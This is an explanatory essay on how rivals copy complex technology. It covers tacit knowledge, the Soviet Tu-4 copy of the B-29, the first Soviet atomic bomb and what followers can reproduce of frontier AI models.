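# Copying complex technology: the B-29, nuclear weapons, IBM mainframes, chipmaking machines and frontier AI

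## What it takes to copy a machine

States and firms have often tried to copy a machine that a rival built first. Soviet engineers did this with an American bomber, then with the atomic bomb and IBM's mainframe computers. Chinese firms are now trying to do it with the machines that print circuits on silicon chips. Some copiers relied on reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. Others had stolen drawings or hired people who had worked on the original, and many combined these methods. These attempts can help show how much of the original cost and time a copier saves when a rival has already shown that a thing is possible. The same question now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers try to match models that others have released, but the answer for aircraft and bombs may not apply there.

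### What a copier holds and what it must supply

Someone copying a machine can start out knowing only that the original works. They may also have a specimen, such as a captured aircraft or a purchased computer, along with documents or people who built the original.

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter from the early Cold War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the one atomic secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible, and that it gave this secret away by announcing the bomb. He thought a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" to it. He expected other countries to build their own bombs in "merely a few years" and mocked the American belief in an exclusive national "know-how".

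The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, but the claim is partly true, because a later builder can skip the work of finding out whether a thing is possible at all. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, recounts how Vannevar Bush, who organised American wartime research, set up three separate National Academy committees on fission weapons. Bush went back to President Roosevelt for approval only after the third had stated that a weapon was feasible in a reasonable time.

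Wiener's forecast of a few years also assumes that many countries already have able scientists and laboratory facilities. For nuclear weapons, Dennis lists what a builder must find at home: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, a test site, money, and institutions able to run a very large construction project. Dennis calls the list incomplete. Most of it falls under the industrial base, meaning the materials, parts, machines, suppliers and trained workers that a product requires. A blueprint doesn't provide any of these, so a copier that has perfect drawings but no supplier for one of the alloys has to create that supplier.

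### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge can be written down in documents such as drawings and manuals. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work, which documents do not carry. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, and is usually summarised by a line from Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009): "we can know more than we can tell".

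Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) uses everyday examples such as riding a bicycle. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, even if her theory of it is entirely wrong. Polanyi also answers the objection that teachers do teach skills. He argues that any instruction leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by intelligent effort, and that a pupil who closes it has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell.

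The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge more loosely, as whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or simply have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Including knowledge that simply has not been set out matters for copying, because a copier can use trial and error to recover what nobody thought to write down, though this takes effort.

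*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how a significant number of Iran's uranium centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves. At first the engineers had no idea why. They then found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat and skin were enough to wreck a machine spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. The technicians only needed to wear fabric gloves, but the Iranians lost a number of centrifuges and, Carrigan reckons, probably weeks of work before they learned this.

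### The laser builders

Collins had come to the subject through lasers. In the summer of 1971 he tracked down seven British laboratories that had built, or were building, a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had got the first one working in early 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The machine was small, its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried and there was by then a considerable literature.

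The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged people with it. Collins mapped twelve transfers of know-how between laboratories, and in four of them someone had moved for a longer stay. Every laboratory that taught another had a working laser of its own, and twice Collins heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser. One British group made what was, as far as they could tell, an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but it did not work, and they gave up because they could not explain why.

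Some of this was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors have done the work but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists who felt they were competing answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

But the builders often did not know which details mattered. Collins described one such detail decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People working from the circuit diagram, which did not show how long the wires were, naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) was too high for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

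A copier who lacks tacit knowledge can waste as much effort on needless precision as on missing an important detail. For a more advanced version of the laser, one source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

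Collins's evidence came from seven laboratories and one device, and he conceded that the field, being new and experimental, was probably unusually well suited to his thesis. He did not claim that building the laser from written sources alone was impossible. A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced laser, and he allowed that someone might re-invent the device without reading anything. A later article also gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances.

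The barrier can last much longer than it did with the lasers. Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which expresses how slowly vibrations in the crystal die away. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge. The barrier can also disappear when manufacturers build the skill into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work, but now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it.

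Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a nuclear programme but does not stop it. A programme without that knowledge will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. The lasers also fit this pattern, except for the group that gave up.

### Seven questions

The same seven questions apply to any attempt to copy a bomber, a mainframe or an AI model.

1. What did the copier hold? A newspaper report and a full set of drawings save very different amounts of work.
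2. Can a copier tell from the product how its maker made it? An engineer can measure a metal part with a gauge, but the part may bear no trace of the furnace temperature or the order of the steps behind it.
3. How near was the copier's industrial base to the original maker's? The British laser builders were well placed here, because most of the money went on mirrors, oscilloscopes and detectors of a kind that any laser laboratory would have.
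4. Did experienced people come? They need not be foreigners. Carrigan found that states which built nuclear weapons almost never recruited abroad for significant work. They sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories and brought them home.
5. Could the copier test the copy against the original? A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so nobody argued about whether it worked. Collins told Physics Today that the physicists then hunting for gravitational waves had no such check, since they disagreed about whether a good detector ought to be detecting anything.
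6. How many copies did the copier need, and of what quality? A working copy is the first one that functions. Production in quantity, at acceptable quality, is a separate achievement and often a much harder one. One of Collins's laser scientists said that the big lasers worked perhaps one day in five, which will do for a physics experiment and would ruin a factory.
7. How fast did the original's maker move on? The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and a copier's matching it. If the leader keeps improving the product, a copier can reproduce the original perfectly and still be behind.

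### What there is to copy in an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each of the model's simple processing units acts on the others. Developers produce the weights by training the model on vast amounts of text and other data, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this first stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, developers refine the model, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights according to how well it did. The computing power used to train models, run experiments and serve users is called compute. Some developers publish the finished weights for anyone to download, and these models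 are called open-weight. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an online service, so customers receive the model's output but not its weights.

Anyone who has the weights and enough chips to run them already has a working copy identical to the original, whereas anyone who captured an aircraft still had to build the copy. But the weights contain no record of the data and training that produced them, and a follower, meaning a developer that tries to match a capability another developer has already shown, usually wants to make and improve such models itself. A follower with access only to the online service has proof that the capability exists and as many outputs as it can collect, which it may use to train its own model (a method called distillation). It will find little in print about how the original was made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes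 such public knowledge as limited for most advanced models, in part because companies protect trade secrets.

Tacit knowledge exists in this field too, but some of it seems easier to recover than a laser builder's. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies three categories of tacit knowledge, taken from Collins, to research papers that leave out details needed to reproduce their results. Some missing details can be found in the code of related papers. Others appear only when somebody runs the program and looks at the errors and training logs. The hardest to find are habits of the whole research community, which show only across many implementations. The team built an AI system that searches for all three in turn. On 40 recent papers, its reconstructions performed on average within about 10 per cent of the original code. Software can therefore now do a fair part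 of what once took a visit to another laboratory, helped by the error messages that a failed program returns and a failed laser does not. However, the system relies on related work with public code, and a follower has much less of that where the leading companies keep their methods to themselves.

The follower also needs resources at home, mainly compute. The safety report put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. Total company spending is larger still. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and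 infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

It is unclear how much of this spending a follower can avoid. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows that the training run that produces the finished model takes only a minority of the compute companies spend on research and development. In theory, a company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on the final run. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. MiniMax did spend a larger share, but Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI called the evidence inconclusive because it had only three companies to compare.

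## The Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber, 1944 to 1952

In 1944 Boeing's B-29 Superfortress was the heaviest bomber yet built and one of the most complex. On 29 July an American crew landed one with electrical trouble at Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast, after a raid on Japanese-held Manchuria. Two more B-29s landed in November, undamaged but low on fuel, according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*. The Soviet Union kept all three aircraft. It was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to provoke it, so it interned the crews and let them out through Iran in January 1945.

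Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, had wanted such a bomber for some time. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, by the museum curator Von Hardesty, reports that the Soviet Union asked for heavy bombers three times under Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its allies, and that Washington refused each time. Soviet designers knew how to build large aircraft, and by 1940 the country had the world's largest force of four-engined bombers, as FAS's *Tu-4 BULL* notes. But the war pushed the factories towards fighters and ground-attack aircraft. By the spring of 1945 the air force had perhaps 15,000 operational aircraft, of which only about 32 were serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type.

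The Soviet engineers therefore started with three complete B-29s, several manuals found on board, and whatever technical material their intelligence services had already stolen. They could also take parts from a fourth B-29, which had crashed. They had to make the production drawings themselves, without help from anyone who had built the plane.

### The order for an exact copy

Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading designer of large aircraft, had been working on a long-range bomber of his own, Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"), since January 1945. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. In June Stalin cancelled it and told Tupolev to copy the B-29 instead.

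Tupolev disliked the idea of copying the B-29. He believed his own design could beat it in range and payload. He had also opposed copying in the early 1930s, when he said that foreign firms only offered "yesterday's designs" (Duffy and Kandalov, *Tupolev*, 1996). He reckoned that Soviet factories would need at least two years to put such a design into production, by which time it would be obsolete. But he had backed buying licences for the Douglas DC-3 airliner and American Wright engines, both of which turned out to matter for the bomber.

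According to Hardesty, Stalin insisted on an exact copy because he thought a single concession would lead to a cascade of modifications and slow everything down. This was sound engineering, because Boeing had already found a set of parts that worked together, and a team that copied them exactly did not have to repeat the search.

But the order allowed exceptions from the start. *История отечественной авиапромышленности* (Засыпкин, Костырченко and colleagues, 2011), a history of the Russian aircraft industry based on archives, dates the government's decision to 6 June 1945. About two weeks later, the aircraft ministry issued instructions that required a match down to small details, except for the engines, guns, batteries, short-wave radio and the equipment that identified friendly aircraft. They also called for the first aircraft by June 1946. Duffy and Kandalov write that Tupolev had told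 Stalin he needed at least three years, and that Stalin had answered that the bomber was to fly in the air parade of August 1947.

### One aircraft in pieces

Tupolev had one B-29 dismantled in the only hangar at Moscow's Central Airfield large enough to hold it. He kept the second on the ground as a reference and the third flying, so that test pilots could measure its performance and learn to handle it. Having the originals gave his team an unusually good way to check their work. When Soviet factories sent in their versions of a part, the team laid them out beside the American original, compared weights and test reports, and very often sent the part back.

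The team numbered, measured, weighed and photographed each component, then gave it to a design group to reproduce. They identified the metals by spectral analysis, which detects the elements in a sample from the light it gives off. This does not show how the maker treated the metal, and the Soviet metal industry had to change several of its standard techniques. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were even harder to reproduce. The national institute for aviation materials studied everything in the aircraft and ordered from factories whatever the country did not yet make.

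Smithsonian magazine reports about 105,000 parts and 40,000 detailed drawings by a thousand draughtsmen. Other accounts give 105,000 as the number of drawings. The parts figure is better supported because it comes from a 12-year investigation that used interviews and newly declassified documents, the results of which CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reported in 2001. Most of the work took place far from Tupolev's hangar, though counts of the organisations involved vary. Hardesty gives 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, institutes and other bodies, while Засыпкин and colleagues give more than 500 factories and research institutes.

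The main assembly plant, in Kazan on the Volga, also had to be largely rebuilt for the new aircraft. It set up three new workshops, re-equipped thirteen others, moved 2,200 pieces of equipment and installed 400 more. At the peak, 675 engineers were working out the production methods and tooling. One of the new workshops was for lofting, in which workers draw the aircraft's curves at full size and cut templates from them, so that parts made in different places fit together. Soviet industry had learned this method before the war, when it bought the licence for the DC-3, a simpler aircraft that it copied with the original maker's cooperation.

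### One-sixteenth of an inch

The standard aluminium skin of the B-29 was 1/16 inch (1.5875 mm) thick. Soviet mills worked in metric sizes, and according to Military Review's *The first Soviet strategic bomber Tu-4*, none would make sheet of this thickness because they had no suitable rolls, gauges or measuring tools. The engineers first considered rounding the thickness off.

For a given area of the same alloy, weight is proportional to thickness. Rounding down from the original 1.5875 mm to 1.5 mm makes the skin 5.5 per cent lighter (1.5 ÷ 1.5875 = 0.945), and using 1.8 mm makes it 13.4 per cent heavier (1.8 ÷ 1.5875 = 1.134). The pull that a sheet can withstand is also proportional to its thickness, but its stiffness against bending is proportional to the cube of the thickness, so a 1.5 mm sheet is about 16 per cent less stiff than the original and a 1.8 mm sheet is about 46 per cent stiffer.

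Using a thinner or thicker skin panel also affects other parts of the aircraft. A thinner panel may buckle under a load that the original would carry, so it needs extra stiffeners, which add back some of the weight saved and require new rivet holes. If the panel is thicker, the frames under it must shrink by a fifth of a millimetre to keep the outer shape the same. The heavier aircraft then needs a longer runway or more power, more fuel to fly as far, and perhaps a stronger undercarriage, which adds still more weight. Electrical cable has the same problem. A thinner wire has more resistance and runs hotter, while a thicker one adds weight along its whole length.

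The engineers calculated how much strength each part needed and chose a slightly thicker or thinner Soviet sheet for it, having given up on a single replacement thickness. According to Smithsonian magazine, the sheets ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 mm, which made some areas of the aircraft stronger than Boeing's. Thinner sheets could offset the weight added by thicker ones. In a simplified case, a skin with 1.8 mm sheet on 29 per cent of its area and 1.5 mm on the rest would weigh the same as one made entirely of 1/16-inch sheet. Officials also accepted smaller safety margins than Soviet rules normally required. The finished bomber was only about 340 kilograms, or one per cent, heavier than the B-29.

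Duffy and Kandalov disagree, saying that Tupolev kept the American thicknesses for both skin and wiring, and that Soviet craftsmen in many industries went on using imperial measurements for more than twenty years afterwards. Andrei Kandalov had worked at the Tupolev bureau for over half a century, so his account deserves some weight. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, as Hardesty does, that the mills could not supply American sizes and that engineers had to recalculate the aluminium parts. Both accounts may be partly right if imperial sizes survived in fittings and other components that a factory could machine individually.

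### What they did not copy, and what they copied after all

Thanks to an earlier licence, Soviet engineers could adapt an engine they already knew instead of copying the B-29's Wright R-3350, a new and troublesome engine of 2,200 horsepower. Soviet factories had been building and adapting other Wright engines since Tupolev encouraged the government to buy a licence in 1929. Arkadiy Shvetsov, who led this work, already had a large engine derived from the same line, and developed it into the ASh-73TK of about 2,300 horsepower. The Soviet engineers did copy the American turbochargers, which compress the thin air at high altitude so that an engine keeps its power.

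Tupolev replaced the B-29's machine guns with heavier Soviet 23 mm cannon. The radio was a newer American type, which Soviet engineers knew from B-25 bombers supplied under Lend-Lease. Hardesty also lists the radar as a departure from the B-29. The original plan had been to buy American AN/APQ-13 radar sets.

That was part of a much longer list. Засыпкин and colleagues record that the Soviet government hoped to buy starters, propellers, bearings, spark plugs, wheels and blind-landing equipment in the United States. It also wanted 60 kinds of instrument and 50 kinds of material, including 35 tonnes of stainless steel. But relations were worsening, and the Americans set terms that the Soviet government could not meet. Soviet industry had to make these things itself, with at least one exception. It could not produce large enough tyres for the landing gear, so Soviet agents bought them in the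 West as war surplus.

I. I. Toropov led the Soviet work on the B-29's remote gun control and produced a working version, which amazed even Tupolev. Western observers had expected Soviet engineers to fail at this. The B-29 needed remote control because its crew sat in pressurised compartments, which ruled out large openings for hand-held guns. Gunners looked through sights inside transparent domes, and General Electric computers turned their aim into movements of turrets elsewhere on the aircraft. A gunner could take over any turret he could aim properly. The system needed intricate parts and switches that Soviet industry had never made.

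Засыпкин and colleagues attribute most of the delay to the on-board equipment, much of which Soviet industry had to create from nothing. This equipment required twenty times as much labour as the instruments of the Pe-8, the Soviet Union's own wartime heavy bomber.

### Fear and deputy ministers

Stalin controlled the programme through Lavrentiy Beria, the feared security chief who also ran the atomic bomb project. Stalin also removed the wartime head of the aircraft industry and the commander of the air force, blaming them for the lack of a long-range bomber. Tupolev already knew the danger he faced, because the secret police had arrested him in 1937 on false charges and he had designed his main wartime bomber as a prisoner. According to CBS News, people on the B-29 project worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

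Getting the right parts to Moscow in the right order took coordination as well as fear. Soviet ministries had little contact with one another below the top, so an aircraft designer normally had no authority over a rubber or radio factory. Stalin changed this by making Tupolev's technical decisions binding on every ministry. Tupolev then asked A. I. Mikoyan, a deputy head of the government, to have each ministry name one person responsible for its parts. These were often deputy ministers, and they had to explain any late or shoddy work to Beria. For each part, Tupolev's dispatcher filled out four cards, which went to Tupolev, the aircraft ministry, the supplying ministry and the factory. The design bureau displayed the components on two floors as they came in, with the name of the responsible manager beside each.

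The system seems to have worked well for getting the project priority and attention. It helped less with technical problems, since the first aircraft flew eleven months after the date in the ministry's order. Fear also made sensible changes harder. When Tupolev's team wanted to fit the better radio, the air force agreed that it was better but would not formally consent because of Stalin's instructions. Instead, it accepted a written promise from the design bureau that the radio would meet all requirements.

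This atmosphere also helps explain the stories of blind copying later told in the West, including one that the Soviet engineers had reproduced flak damage on the wings. They did copy a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colours of the interior paint. Leonid Kerber, a radio and navigation specialist who worked closely with Tupolev, told Hardesty in 1991 that such stories were partly true but that Westerners had missed the reason. Copying even trivial details, he explained, gave Beria's police less cause to accuse the team of disobeying Stalin. The same engineers changed the engines, the guns and the thickness of the skin, so they were not copying blindly.

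Hardesty acknowledges that knowledge of how the aircraft was built rests largely on Kerber's writings, which first circulated in the early 1970s as underground literature. Kerber was writing a biography of his own chief, Tupolev, and flatters him as a shrewd man who outmanoeuvred the police. The orders, dates and delivery figures are less doubtful, because Засыпкин and colleagues had archives and factory histories to draw on. The explanation of the fuselage patch is plausible but depends on one man's memory.

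### From first flight to service

The new bomber, now called the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. On 3 August three of them flew over the Moscow air parade, and Western observers at first took them for the three missing B-29s. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version called the Tu-70, which showed that the Soviet Union was building its own. The achievement was at that point smaller than it looked, because the Tu-70 contained parts from the dismantled B-29.

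The first batch was punctual, as Hardesty calls it, only in meeting the parade deadline. Засыпкин and colleagues describe the aircraft that flew in May as essentially experimental. Its engines had a service life of just 25 hours, and many pieces of equipment were missing. It took another year to get components and raise the engine life to 200 hours. When the air force accepted its first Tu-4, on 31 March 1948, 59 others on the factory airfield had not passed inspection. The Kazan plant delivered only 17 by the end of that year.

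On the Soviet copies, propellers ran out of control, de-icing systems failed and landing gear stuck. These failures and the waiting aircraft are hard to reconcile with Duffy and Kandalov's statement that the official tests passed without serious problems. One test pilot had an engine fire and ordered his crew to jump. Nine of the eleven had jumped by the time the fire went out, and he landed the aircraft. The B-29's engines had also overheated in its early days. "Our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones," the director of the Tupolev museum told an audience in 2001, according to CBS News.

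Once the faults were corrected, the copy was close to the original. Duffy and Kandalov give it a top speed of 570 km/h, against 576 km/h for the B-29, and a range with five tonnes of bombs of 4,900 km, against 5,000 km.

The time saved is less impressive than the legend suggests.

| | B-29 | Tu-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification or order | early 1940 | June 1945 |
| First flight | September 1942 (about 32 months) | May 1947 (23 months) |
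| Hundredth aircraft accepted | January 1944 (about 48 months) | 1949 (43 to 54 months) |
| Combat or regular service | June 1944 (about 53 months) | 1949 (43 to 54 months) |

The copy took about nine months less than the original to reach its first flight, but the Soviets had lost most or all of that lead by the hundredth aircraft. The Americans also built far faster. They accepted their 3,000th B-29 in June 1945, the month of Stalin's order. Nuclear Companion's *Manufacturing Marvel* puts their peak output at 375 a month, while Kazan delivered 120 Tu-4s in all of 1949.

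However, the two countries started under different conditions. The United States spent about $3 billion on the B-29, more than on its atomic bomb, and its factories were never bombed or overrun. A better comparison would be with how long Soviet industry would have taken to develop its own bomber. Nobody can know this, but Samolet 64 was short of the same kind of bombing and navigation equipment that later delayed the Tu-4. Tupolev would probably have waited about as long for that equipment, and would also have had to perfect an untried airframe.

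The usual figure for total production is 847 aircraft, out of 1,000 Stalin had ordered. Zasypkin and colleagues give 1,295. Their table lists deliveries by factory and year from 1948 to 1953 and cites the state economic archive. The sources do not explain the difference of 448 aircraft, which is too large to come from counting a few prototypes.

### An obsolete bomber and a better industry

Tupolev's warning about yesterday's designs came true. The American B-36, which had intercontinental range, entered service in 1948, while the Soviet air force was still accepting its first Tu-4s. A Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight. The B-47, a swept-wing jet bomber, first flew in December 1947, only seven months after the Tu-4. American B-29 losses in the Korean War, which began in 1950, confirmed that bombers of this kind were out of date.

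The Tu-4 was still useful. In October 1951 one dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered such weapons for many years. A fair estimate of the delay is five years, since the Tu-4 entered service in 1949 and its jet-powered successor, the Tu-16, in 1954. The delay might have been longer, because the Soviet aircraft industry developed the Tu-16 with experience from the Tu-4 programme.

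Most historians of the project consider this effect on industry more important than the aircraft itself. Soviet factories learned to make pressurised cabins for several crew members, remote-controlled turrets, airborne radar, new alloys and synthetic materials, and riveted joints that hold air pressure. Tupolev's bureau later developed transports and larger bombers from the design. Dmitry Markov, Tupolev's deputy on the Tu-4, later led the work on the Tu-16. In the space programme, Sergei Korolev adopted the project's method of holding ministries responsible for their parts.

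It is harder to say how much of the modernisation came from copying the B-29. By mid-1946 the Soviet aircraft industry had also taken 66,000 machine tools, presses and other pieces of equipment from Germany. Britain sold it Rolls-Royce jet engines, which powered Tupolev's first jet bombers. The case that the Tu-4 modernised Soviet industry is strongest for electronics and pressurised cabins, because neither the German equipment nor the British engines gave factories much practice with those parts of the B-29. Stalin's refusal to accept a simpler bomber forced hundreds of suppliers to make things they would otherwise have avoided.

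## The first Soviet and British atomic bombs, 1945 to 1952

While Tupolev's engineers were taking a B-29 apart, Soviet physicists were copying an American bomb that they could not examine. They had a published American history of the project and stolen documents, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but none of them had worked on the original. They tested their copy on 29 August 1949, four years after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

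An atomic bomb needs either plutonium or enriched uranium. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, where uranium undergoes a controlled chain reaction. Enriched uranium comes from plants that separate a rare form of uranium from the common one. Either way, a country has to build a new industry before it can build a bomb, and the Soviet Union spent most of its four years doing this.

### What Moscow received

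The Soviet Union's first clue to secret foreign atomic research was that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. As Vladimir Shamberg recounts in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), the physicist Georgi Flerov noticed this, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. A Soviet intelligence officer drew the same conclusion and asked agents abroad to find out where the research was going on.

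In September 1941 a Soviet agent in London reported a British estimate that a bomb would take two years. By July 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, had analysed 237 intelligence reports from the United States. Only ten concerned a bomb. Most of the rest were about how to make the material for one, and dealt with separating uranium, building reactors and the chemistry of uranium.

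The most important source was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had settled in Britain and approached the Soviet embassy on his own initiative. He moved to the United States in 1944 with other British scientists and worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Fuchs told a Soviet courier in September 1945 how fast the Americans were producing bomb material. The following month Beria, whom Stalin had just put in charge of the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb.

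At least three other people spied at Los Alamos. Historians identified the last of them, the technician Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019). The New York Times then suggested that Seborer had probably known more than the others. Alan Carr's *Oscar Seborer* (2020), an article from the Los Alamos laboratory, rejects this. Seborer was a junior soldier who would have seen only his own groups' work, whereas Fuchs attended meetings across the laboratory and had also helped design an enrichment plant. Carr considers Fuchs almost unique among senior researchers in knowing both how to design the weapon and how to make the material for it.

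### A guide and a check

Tupolev's engineers could compare a Soviet part with the American one, but documents about the bomb could not be checked that way, and Soviet leaders at first doubted that theirs were genuine. Beria suspected that the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into huge and useless spending, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet project. Kurchatov also worried that the reports might be fabricated, though he wrote that they let his scientists skip many laborious stages.

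Almost none of those scientists knew that the reports existed. Kurchatov passed on what he had read by proposing lines of research and raising ideas in seminars, and the physicists then did the work independently. This took longer, since they were solving problems that the Americans had already solved. But if a Soviet team reached the figure in a stolen report without having seen it, Kurchatov had more reason to trust both the report and the team. Some of the designers learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American plan.

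Before Hiroshima, the project was too small to make much use of this material. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory employed 74 people, 25 of them scientists. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a committee under Beria with power over every ministry, and told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. Stalin had received secret reports on the subject for years but gave the project this priority only after the bombing, which supports Wiener's claim that the Americans gave away their main secret by using the bomb.

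### Copying a design they could improve on

In 1992 Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, publicly acknowledged that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one. His team had needed many experiments and calculations to check the plans. Once it was satisfied that they were authentic, it chose the American design because the Americans had already shown that it worked. Khariton and his colleague Yurii Smirnov later wrote that any other choice would have been irresponsible, given the tension with the United States and how much depended on the first test.

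Another reason for copying was that Stalin and Beria did not trust Soviet scientists to design their own bomb. The scientists also had reason to be cautious. Veterans of the project told Khariton and Smirnov that Beria kept a list of the reward each person would receive if the test succeeded and the punishment if it failed, with execution for those at the top.

The distrust was misplaced. Soviet designers began experiments on their own design in the spring of 1948, and by 1949 a group of them had shown that it was better than the American one. When they tested it in 1951, it was twice as powerful as the copy and weighed little more than half as much. Khariton and Smirnov admit that the decision to copy had slowed this work. Unlike Tupolev, the bomb designers got to build both their own design and the copy, which came two years earlier.

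On the day of the test, Beria was still worried about whether the Soviet bomb was like the American one. He telephoned a Soviet physicist at an observation post who had watched an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1946, and asked whether the explosion looked the same. Beria called Stalin only after the physicist had reassured him.

### Where the four years went

The dates in Shamberg's account, which rests on Russian publications of the 1990s, show how late the plutonium came.

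| Step | Date | Months after Stalin's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research reactor starts | December 1946 | 16 |
| Production reactor reaches full power | June 1948 | 34 |
| Chemical plant delivers its first plutonium | February 1949 | 42 |
| Metallurgists make the first small piece of plutonium metal | April 1949 | 44 |
| Plutonium parts ready, and test | August 1949 | 48 |

A shortage of uranium held up the research reactor. Kurchatov needed about 50 tonnes of pure metal, but in April 1945 the mines in Soviet Central Asia employed 565 people and sent some of their ore down from the Pamir mountains on donkeys. A Soviet mission to defeated Germany found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds, which filled the gap. Soviet factories then took six months to learn how to turn such compounds into metal, compared with 23 months in the United States. Nikolaus Riehl, one of about 300 German specialists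 and skilled workers in the Soviet Union by the end of 1948, helped them and received the country's highest civilian decoration for this work. However, the Germans had never built a bomb, and Beria's officials kept them away from the design of the Soviet one.

Occupied and allied countries went on supplying most of the uranium. Between 1947 and 1949, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland supplied about 1,630 tonnes, four-fifths of the total, while the Central Asian mines produced about 400 tonnes. The reactors also needed very pure graphite. The Moscow factory assigned to make it had to adopt a new process and replace all its equipment.

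Engineers began designing the production reactor in March 1946, nine months before the research reactor first ran. Starting that early would have been a much bigger gamble for a country that did not know such reactors worked. About 45,000 people, mostly prisoners, built the reactor and its chemical and metal plants in the Urals. Once running, the reactor broke down several times, and engineers shut it down from January to late March 1949 for major repairs.

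Two more plants had to extract the plutonium from highly radioactive material and shape it into precise parts. The Smyth Report, the published American history, was little help with this work. Dennis counts the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the real secrets of the American project. Soviet chemists had practised on milligrams since 1947, but the metal plant received its first material only in February 1949. It finished the parts at the beginning of August, and the test took place later that month.

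The Americans took 31 months to get from their first chain reaction, in December 1942, to their first test, and the Soviet Union took 32. Soviet scientists knew what they were trying to build and had hundreds of reports on how the Americans had done it, but this stage was largely construction, and they still had to do all of it. The war had also devastated their country, so what they knew about the American project may have saved them some time even though they took about as long.

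Enriched uranium gave them even more trouble. Soviet scientists chose gaseous diffusion, in which a uranium gas passes through very fine filters, because the Smyth Report described it. They couldn't make the filters from the report, and nine institutions competed to develop one. When the first sections of the plant started in 1948, machinery broke down and almost no enriched gas reached the end of the line. The managers consulted some of the German specialists, who were astonished by the scale of the plant and had nothing to suggest. Beria gave the managers three months and told them to prepare for prison if they failed.

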